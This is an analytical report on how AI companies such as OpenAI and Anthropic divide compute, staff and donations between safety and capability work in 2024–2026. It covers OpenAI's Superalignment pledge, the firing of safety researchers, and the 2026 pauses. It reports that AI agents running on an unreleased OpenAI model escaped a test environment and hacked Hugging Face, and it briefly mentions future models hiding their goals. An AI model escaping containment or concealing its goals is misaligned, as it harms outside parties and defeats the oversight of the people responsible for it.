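OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake. This is much stronger evidence that equity can affect what people say than the 2023 letter is, because the agreement itself tied employees' equity to what they said about the company.

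OpenAI backed down in 2024 after press coverage, telling current and former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed. It said it had never done so. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute questionnaire, OpenAI said its agreements no longer had non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public statements, but not reports to regulators or within the company. A critic who leaves OpenAI therefore no longer faces the old threat to vested equity, but still loses any unvested equity.

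### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. It had been investigating a leak about the design of its models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

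OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also told reporters that Signal, the messaging app they used, wasn't approved for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

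The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

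All three had warned colleagues about new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. Korbak believes this is why OpenAI dismissed him, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). But the order of events doesn't prove that the warnings led to the dismissals. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence for its own account either. It would help to know whether OpenAI treated other staff the same way for using disappearing messages.

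In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. The lawmakers also cited a report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two other employees had warned executives that new models were poorly monitored. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

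Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, and both had worked on its team for controlling future superintelligent AI, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The dismissals could reflect a pattern of punishing people who care about safety. It is also possible that safety researchers talk to outside experts more than other staff do, so a strict confidentiality rule would catch more of them even if OpenAI applied it equally to everyone.

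The dismissals can discourage other employees whatever the motive. If staff don't know which rule the three broke, their safest choice is to avoid outside safety groups altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. That is a second-hand report from someone in dispute with the company, but the staff survey described earlier could test it.

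### Careers in safety and capability research

Public pay figures don't show whether safety researchers earn less than capability researchers. In 2026, Anthropic advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, without separating the two kinds of work. At the listing price, Anthropic's employees held equity worth an average of about $44 million each, more than 50 times the highest of those salaries, although a few very large holdings raise the average.

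Because the share price rose so fast, a person's start date can affect their wealth more than their job does. Benson estimates that someone hired in 2023 or 2024 could end up much richer than a senior colleague hired in 2026. A safety researcher hired in 2023 could therefore have far more money than a capability researcher hired in 2026. The pay gap that probably affects safety research most is between AI companies and the universities and nonprofits that can't offer equity.

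Companies also attract researchers with chips. When several researchers left the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI early in 2026, Fortune (2026) listed access to chips among the difficulties facing small AI companies. Besides having less access to chips, safety researchers outside the large companies usually can't study unreleased models. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but excluded the designs of its models.

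Companies are more willing to publish safety research, which may help safety researchers build a public reputation that is useful when they look for another job. But researchers still need permission to publish. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

There seems to be no public data comparing promotion in the two fields, but reorganisations give some indication of how secure a safety career is. By Kokotajlo's count, the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16 during 2024, the year the company closed its Superalignment team. Early in 2026, OpenAI also closed its seven-person mission alignment team and made the team's leader "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team's job was to promote the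 company's mission, so closing it didn't necessarily reduce safety research.

Reorganisations can be hard to interpret even when people agree on the facts. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the two descriptions are compatible. A young researcher might still see frequent changes like these as a reason to choose capability research.

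Safety researchers who lose confidence in one company can move to another. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she reports to Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 after saying that safety had become a lower priority than products. Competition for staff makes these moves easier because a new employer can offer equity to replace what a researcher gives up by leaving.

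A move like Vallone's doesn't change the total number of safety researchers. It helps if the new employer gives the researcher more chips or takes their advice more seriously. But it can leave the old employer with fewer people who would object to a dangerous release. If that company is the one most likely to build a dangerous model first, the move could increase the overall risk even though the researcher gets more done.

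### Whether to work inside an AI company

People who want AI to be safe disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, thinks a leading but careful AI project could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. It recommends some jobs at AI companies, including some that don't involve safety work, but it warns people to take great care before joining an organisation that might do enormous harm.

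Others who favour working inside AI companies argue that the companies will build very powerful AI with or without safety researchers, and that if a careful person turns down a job, someone less concerned about safety will take it. Colleagues also influence each other, so a company with many worried employees may become more cautious. Some think a worried capability engineer can be especially persuasive, because executives can't dismiss the warning as just part of a safety researcher's job.

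Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety research inside AI companies does more harm than good. In Ellen's view, safety researchers can't keep up with the growing complexity of the systems, their methods help companies turn models into products, and managers can move them to other work when competition increases. Ellen also argues that visible safety research helps companies recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and win customers, which Ellen calls "safety-washing".

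Ellen also answers the objection that someone else would take the job. One refusal may achieve little, but if career advisers and a whole community stopped supporting these jobs, many people would learn that these groups consider the companies' conduct unacceptable. This depends on enough people refusing together, because if only the most careful researchers refuse, the companies keep developing AI with less careful staff.

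The events of 2026 give some evidence for both sides. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack revealed much more than OpenAI had first reported, and its main technical contact was a safety researcher at OpenAI. But OpenAI cited its published safety research when it defended dismissing that researcher. The research may be valuable and still improve the company's image, so the existence of a safety team doesn't settle the argument. It would be more informative to know how often safety staff have changed a release date, stopped a training run or obtained more chips.

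### Whistleblower protection

The United States has no general law protecting employees of private companies who report that AI is dangerous. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the most serious AI risks aren't illegal. Most states protect only people who report a violation of the law. California's SB 53 goes further, but Sayidali and colleagues explain that it protects safety disclosures only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

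The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if they have no proof. It would cover current and former employees and contractors but wouldn't offer cash rewards, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to speed up its passage in late September 2026. Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Grassley's bill was still pending in November.

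Company policies fill some of the gaps, but their coverage varies. In the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, OpenAI said its policy covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken, while xAI's covered only violations of the law. OpenAI also said it broadly protected disclosures to outsiders, but its explanation mentioned only government agencies. An employee who shares a concern with a journalist or a nonprofit such as METR may therefore have no protection under that policy.

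Even under a good law, an employee would still have to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to prove that a dismissal like this was retaliation. An employee considering whether to speak up has to allow for years of dispute and the loss of unvested equity.

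Employees who want to reveal how little a company gives safety research have especially weak legal protection. Suppose a company promised safety research 20 percent of its compute and gave it 2 percent. Breaking that promise may not be illegal, and a low share of compute probably isn't a "substantial and specific" danger, so Grassley's bill might not protect an employee who reports it. If the company were listed and had told investors that safety research was getting 20 percent, the employee might instead be able to report securities fraud. US law already protects people who report such fraud and sometimes rewards them.

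## Dividing compute and staff inside a company

Employees, donors and regulators can argue for giving safety research a larger share of resources, but executives decide which teams get chips and people. For example, in 2023 OpenAI created a team to research how to control superintelligence and promised a fixed amount of computing power for the work, but the team received far less than it expected. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training and moved resources to safety work.

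### Asking for chips at OpenAI

According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI gave its research teams compute budgets in 2023 and 2024 and reviewed them every quarter. Between reviews, a team with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond its budget. Early in 2026, researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

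A safety team therefore competes with every other team several times a year, and chips are scarce and expensive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company wouldn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for people. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), so 1% of that compute costs about $500 million a year.

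Executives refuse many requests that have nothing to do with safety. Ten current and former employees told reporters that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models often got no resources, or too few to test their ideas, and that the teams behind the image and video generators felt neglected. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this, saying that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. Both sides could be right, since a lot of long-term research is about language models. Either way, a refused request is weak evidence that executives are neglecting safety, unless they had promised the team a certain amount.

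### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made such a promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

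The pledge was for a fixed amount, but its size was unclear because "secured" could mean only the chips already running or also those OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and its total then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. These are the shares of each year's total that the pledge would provide:

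| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

OpenAI would provide 80 units over the four years under the first reading and 20 under the other two. If 20 units were enough, OpenAI could wait until the fourth year and keep the whole promise with 2.5 percent of that year's compute, even though the pledge sounded like a fifth of the company's resources.

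OpenAI may have had a reason to use most of the compute late. Its plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Until that system existed, the researchers might not have needed so many chips. But if this was the reason, OpenAI could have told the team when to expect the chips.

It was also unclear who would receive the compute. At the top of the announcement, OpenAI described the new team and promised the compute to "this effort", so many readers assumed that the team would get all of it. Further down, OpenAI called the team its chief bet in basic research but said it expected many teams to contribute. It also said that the team's work was in addition to existing safety work on current models such as ChatGPT. The announcement most naturally reads as promising the compute to superintelligence alignment work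 by any team, but not to routine safety work on current products.

### What the Superalignment team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

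The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or equity. But Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His posts support the claim of a shortage, but he gave no percentage.

Some accounts also put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, attributing the figure to a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. Kahn's article can't confirm this, because a source there used "1% or 2%" only as a hypothetical example of how little OpenAI might provide in each of the first three years under one reading of the pledge.

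More compute would probably have helped OpenAI's team, even if it couldn't have used a fifth of the company's chips straight away. The team had about 25 people at the end, which might have been too few to use that many chips. But it was asking for more chips than it got, and one source said that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. It still published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

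Most of Kahn's sources linked the shortage to the team's loss of influence. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that. Another said it had existed from the start. If so, Sutskever's absence can't fully explain it.

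OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted the team's approach to safety. When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and emphasised rigorous testing and close links between safety and capabilities. Kahn interpreted this as a preference for testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. An executive with that preference could refuse the Superalignment team's requests and still want more safety research of another kind, though this doesn't excuse breaking a promise about a specific problem.

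### The end of the team and OpenAI's later account

In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI closed the team and moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes raised the possibility that the change would help, but acknowledged that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may find it easier to influence that model. But they no longer have a separate budget, which makes it much harder to check how much compute they get.

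Later in 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had promised at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said that it was still upholding this commitment, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just by one team.

OpenAI was partly right, because the 2023 announcement did say that many teams would contribute. But the reply changed "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety", which could include testing ChatGPT for misuse, and changed four years to several. The broader definition let OpenAI count work that it had described in 2023 as additional to the new team's.

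The reply didn't say how much compute had been used. The team closed about a fifth of the way through the four years, when an even schedule would have delivered about a fifth of the promised compute. Kahn's sources suggest that the team, at least, didn't receive that much. But OpenAI had never promised an even schedule, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so nobody outside the company can show that it has broken the literal promise, although it did break the promise as the team understood it.

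### OpenAI slows down in 2026

Safety work at OpenAI gained resources much faster in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents running on an unreleased model escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't know about it for a week, according to Fortune (2026). The company then shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and reward, on its newest models intended for release.

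A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might have "Critical" hacking abilities under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. The company restricted Astra to more secure computing environments, and many Astra jobs stopped until engineers could move them. Engineers moved safety and alignment jobs first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

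OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). But Altman later called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy (Mint, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*). The attack probably caused much of the change, or at least sped it up.

How much compute OpenAI moved is less clear than the pause. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported a shift of resources towards safety, and Altman said in that interview, as quoted by thezvi, that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. OpenAI also said it was giving more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

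A more precise but unconfirmed figure, attributed to Chen, is that OpenAI moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. On a compute budget of $50 billion a year, that would be $2.5 billion to $5 billion. But OpenAI gave no such share in its August post, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to all compute or only research compute, and whether it includes monitoring.

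OpenAI has published data on where its chips went after it restricted Astra. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the decrease. For that to be true, the other models must have started with almost three times as many chips as Astra:

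0.85 × 59.2% ÷ 17.2% ≈ 2.9

Of every 100 chips in the data, the number used for Astra fell from about 25 to 10, while the number used for other models rose from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2 percent. The data don't separate safety research from capability research, so some of the chips may have gone to safety experiments on other models. The data also cover only one week, but they show that a company can restrict a model and still use almost as much compute as before. To increase safety research, executives also have to assign the freed chips to it.

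Monitoring uses a lot of compute too. OpenAI estimated that it costs roughly 20 percent of the compute used by the models it monitors. If those models used 30 percent of the company's compute, monitoring them would take an amount equal to another 6 percent:

30% × 20% = 6%

An OpenAI employee joked that the matching number meant the company had achieved superalignment. But the 2023 pledge was for research, and most of this compute runs safeguards on models already in training or use.

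An OpenAI spokesperson said that Astra was weeks late, partly because of the pause after the attack and partly because of extra safety work. OpenAI released it on 3 September. Altman said that the slowdown mostly affected models further in the future, so the company protected the product closest to earning money. In November, OpenAI said that it had also held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had started to require safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for its next stage.

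### Anthropic delays its next model

In August 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had decided to delay its own next frontier model. It moved pre-training, in which a model first learns from very large amounts of data, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the delay as at least six weeks.

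Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised its own standards, including those for protecting its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and needed time to meet them. Outsiders can't check this explanation. The decision followed a summer in which every major AI company had reported cyber incidents, so Anthropic's leaders had already seen what weak safeguards could lead to.

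Anthropic also moved staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of technical employees had already moved, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now following them. The second group is about 2 percent of the staff if Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, as the share marketplace Hill estimates. It could still be a large addition to the safety teams, because Glass.ai's count of public profiles implies that Anthropic has at most about 170 safety staff, although the count probably misses many.

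Some of these people will protect the company's computers from hackers instead of doing safety research. That work matters a great deal if someone might steal a dangerous model, but it doesn't make the model's goals any safer. Mathur also reports work on better training environments and data, which could improve both alignment and capability. How much safety research increased depends on how many people went to each project and how long they stay, and neither number is public.

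The effect on compute is also uncertain. A six-week delay frees chips for other work, but that work could be serving customers or running capability experiments. Much of the compute freed by Astra's restrictions may have gone to those uses. Anthropic's July measurement put safety at 6 percent of research compute, and repeating it would help show where the chips went.

Reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, while Mathur described a delay to pre-training. The company could have done both. Pausing releases would give up more immediate revenue, because a finished model can earn money as soon as customers have it, while a model that hasn't begun training won't earn anything for months.

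Anthropic is also trying out a rule that gives safety researchers a head start. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research on making future models more capable. People can use it for safety, alignment and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. The rule favours safety without stopping capability research, which continues with older models. But it also gives researchers a reason to label mixed projects as safety work during those two weeks, so someone has to check the labels for the rule to work.

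### Incidents, rivals and revenue

These cases suggest that an incident can quickly increase the resources for safety. In 2024 the Superalignment team couldn't get extra chips for research on a future danger, but in 2026 OpenAI paused valuable training within weeks of an attack by its own agents. The danger was no longer hypothetical, and it could lead to lawsuits, government action and lost customers.

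thezvi quotes Joshua Saxe, who saw the pause as ordinary self-interest, since no company wants to train models that hack their way out of their containers. thezvi largely agreed, and thought that AI companies had invested so little in alignment and oversight that it was now hurting their business. If that is correct, OpenAI's pause is poor evidence of what it would sacrifice for the public when the company itself has less to gain.

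Incidents also influence which safety work gets resources. Better monitoring or stronger barriers could have stopped the Hugging Face attack, so spending on them was easy to justify. But Nathan Calvin, also quoted by thezvi, warned against treating whatever would have prevented that attack as the whole of safety work. Researchers may still struggle to get chips to study a problem that hasn't yet caused an incident, such as a future model that hides its goals.

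Competition usually pushes compute and staff away from safety research. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests and Anthropic's Claude improved at programming. The Irish Times listed Andrea Vallone among those who left OpenAI over its shift towards ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI moved compute from its video app Sora to its programming tool, Codex. Both changes show how fast executives can move chips when a rival gets ahead, though neither shows that OpenAI cut the share it gives to safety.

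Even so, OpenAI slowed down in August while it was behind. ThePrint reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with roughly $40 billion at OpenAI, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pre-training. So a company that falls behind doesn't always become less cautious, though some race experiments suggest it would. A six-week delay is substantial for Anthropic because, as Amodei pointed out, leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

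Revenue from new models adds to this pressure, because each release can bring in customers or keep them from leaving. A safeguard that allows a company to sell a model helps pay for itself, so it is harder to postpone than a two-year project on models that don't exist yet, which is the kind of work the Superalignment team did.

### What leaders believe and what staff can do

Leaders who are worried about AI don't necessarily give safety research more resources. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and made superintelligence alignment his main research focus, but his team still couldn't get the chips. Jakub Pachocki, the current chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In the same essay, published by OpenAI, he promised the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling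 as needed".

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Pachocki also said that OpenAI was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. His two positions are consistent if OpenAI needs to stay at the frontier to influence how others develop AI. But they leave him to judge, under strong commercial pressure, when stopping has become necessary.

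Altman said that nobody should accept a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI hasn't taken such a risk. But people inside the companies give very different estimates of the risk, and Evan Hubinger's is above 10 percent for the next ten years. A limit like Altman's restrains a company only if someone other than its chief executive has a say in the estimate.

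The effect of staff pressure is harder to judge. The departures of 2024 embarrassed OpenAI but didn't save the Superalignment team. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic went viral, but he may already have been planning to, and Anthropic didn't announce its delay for another eleven weeks. OpenAI's August pause came before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused it.

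Since leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo has spoken to current employees at AI companies by invitation. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the companies are continuously debating internally whether they should stop. Staff probably have the most influence when an incident has made executives doubt their plans. Staff can then offer projects that are ready to start, and executives need their help to carry out any reallocation.

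### Investors and voting control

Mills reported that AI companies have trillions of dollars in incentives to keep going. Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on scaling AI over five years, and the companies have to earn a profit on their part of it. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at very high valuations, which they would have to justify with better models. Some of Mills' sources thought these pressures would always outweigh safety.

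Both companies have since delayed models, so "always" is too strong, but the delays have been short. Altman told Fortune that he would be happy to tell investors that OpenAI had to act "extremely against" their financial interest for the good of humanity. He was describing a future decision. Delaying Astra by a few weeks didn't require going that far against investors' interest, and OpenAI still has to persuade new investors to buy its shares.

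Anthropic's leaders have more legal protection from investors because the founders' 50.1 percent vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, leave other shareholders with little power. Shareholders who disliked the six-week delay could complain or sell their shares, but would find it very hard to replace the people who ordered it. Anthropic also has large cash reserves, so it doesn't need investors' approval every few months to keep operating.

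The same structure protects the founders if they decide to give safety research less. Shareholders who want more of it can't outvote them, so the trust is the main check. The trust can choose directors who care about safety, but unless the board asks for regular figures, executives could reduce safety's share of compute and staff for months before the trust finds out.

Legal control can also fail in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned after nearly all the staff demanded it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that three board members who focused on AGI safety were removed around that time. Anthropic's trust has a different legal form, but it could also face staff opposition if it tried to force a large cut in capability research, because employees with valuable shares might side with the founders. Nobody has tested the trust in a dispute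 like that.

### Retreats from promises to pause

Companies have also promised to stop training under certain conditions. Anthropic used to say that it would pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules. Anthropic's explanation for the change started from the case of a single developer pausing to put safety measures in place.

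Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has campaigned for strong action against AI risk for years, and several reviewers share its concerns, which might make their overall judgement harsher. But it is fairly easy to check whether a company weakened a commitment by comparing its old and new policies.

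Within five months of that report, OpenAI had paused some training and Anthropic had delayed a model. Their leaders slowed down without the old promises, so those promises may not have been necessary, but a written threshold did help at OpenAI. Once the company had evidence that Astra might be at the "Critical" level, staff could use its framework as an agreed reason to restrict the model. Without that threshold, they would have had to argue about the danger from scratch while customers were waiting.

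Executives can also end a voluntary pause whenever they choose. The companies can reasonably say that fixed rules written years ago may not suit today's models. But this flexibility lets them change a rule just when it becomes hard to follow, and a team that relied on the rule has no way to object.

### Signs that a promised share is failing

The Superalignment pledge was in trouble long before OpenAI closed the team, and the earliest sign was the lack of a schedule. Unless a team knows how many chips it should get this quarter, nobody can tell whether it is getting too few. A useful promise of compute would specify the total in chip-hours, the amount due each year, and which projects count.

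A second warning sign was that the team had to get its compute through the normal budget. A promised share is supposed to spare a team from competing with products for compute every quarter. If executives can refuse a request while the team is still below its promised amount, the promise has no effect on their decision. A broken cluster or a badly planned experiment might be a good reason for one refusal, but probably not for a year of them.

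People can also look at who argues for a safety team. The Superalignment team depended heavily on Sutskever, and Kahn's sources thought nobody could replace him in arguments over compute. When a senior supporter leaves or loses influence, staff can check whether the team's next budget changes. Several departures from the same team are a stronger sign, especially if people who left separately give the same reason, although researchers also leave for better offers.

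Changes in wording are easier for outsiders to spot. OpenAI's pledge first covered superintelligence alignment and later covered AI safety in general. A company may have good reasons to broaden a category, but it should then recalculate the old figures under the new definition. If it doesn't, the safety share can appear to rise while the original research gets nothing extra.

The 2026 reallocations need different checks. Chips freed by a pause may go to another model, as most of Astra's did, so one check is how many reached safety teams. For Anthropic's transfers, the check is whether the staff are still in their new jobs after the delayed model starts training in January. Executives could quietly send them back to help with the run, and the announcement of more than 100 transfers would still be true.

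## Giving money from outside the budget

Executives can take back chips or people they have moved to safety research, but they can't take back a donor's gift to an outside group. The amount donors might give grew sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic's stock market listing put a public price on its employees' shares. Very little of this money has a fixed purpose yet, so how much reaches safety research depends on why its owners give and what they choose to support.

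### Why people give

In *A Literature Review of Empirical Studies of Philanthropy* (2011), René Bekkers and Pamala Wiepking drew on more than 500 studies to identify eight drivers of giving. All eight could apply to people who became rich through AI:

| Driver | What it means | How it might apply to AI donors |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of need | The donor knows about a problem | Staff see what unreleased models can do |
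| Solicitation | Somebody asks | Charities approach newly rich employees |
| Costs and benefits | Giving has a price and may bring something back | Tax deductions and donation matches lower the price |
| Altruism | The donor cares about the result for others | A donor gives where other funders don't |
| Reputation | Other people approve | A founder signs a public pledge |
| Psychological benefits | Giving feels good or suits the donor's self-image | An employee belongs to a group that admires generosity |
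| Values | The gift fits the donor's beliefs about how the world should be | A donor thinks wealth is too concentrated |
| Efficacy | The donor expects the gift to make a difference | A donor compares charities by their results |

James Andreoni's warm-glow model, from *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), helps to separate altruism from the pleasure of giving. In the model, a donor's satisfaction depends on three amounts:

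U(x, G, g)

Here x is the money the donor keeps, G is the total that everyone gives to the cause, and g is the donor's own gift. A pure altruist cares about x and G, and may give less if somebody else gives the cause $10 million. A donor who wants only the warm glow cares about x and g, so other people's gifts make no difference. Andreoni thought many donors have both motives.

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, expected Anthropic staff to give a lot to causes he supports. He therefore thought his own money would do more good before theirs arrived, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* This was altruistic reasoning, because a donor who wanted only the warm glow of giving would have had no reason to change the timing.

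The largest pledge by AI donors doesn't seem to be mainly about AI safety. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. According to *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), Dario Amodei discussed the pledge in January 2026, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and writing that rich people have an obligation to help. His explanation fits awareness of need and values as motives for giving, but the need he described was inequality.

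Identity probably matters too. Several of the founders have had links to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. Amodei and Jack Clark publicly pledged to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities, and Ben Mann wrote a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. Transformer notes that Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have since distanced themselves from the movement. People can sign a pledge both out of sincere concern and to improve their reputation, and we can't tell from the signature alone which mattered more.

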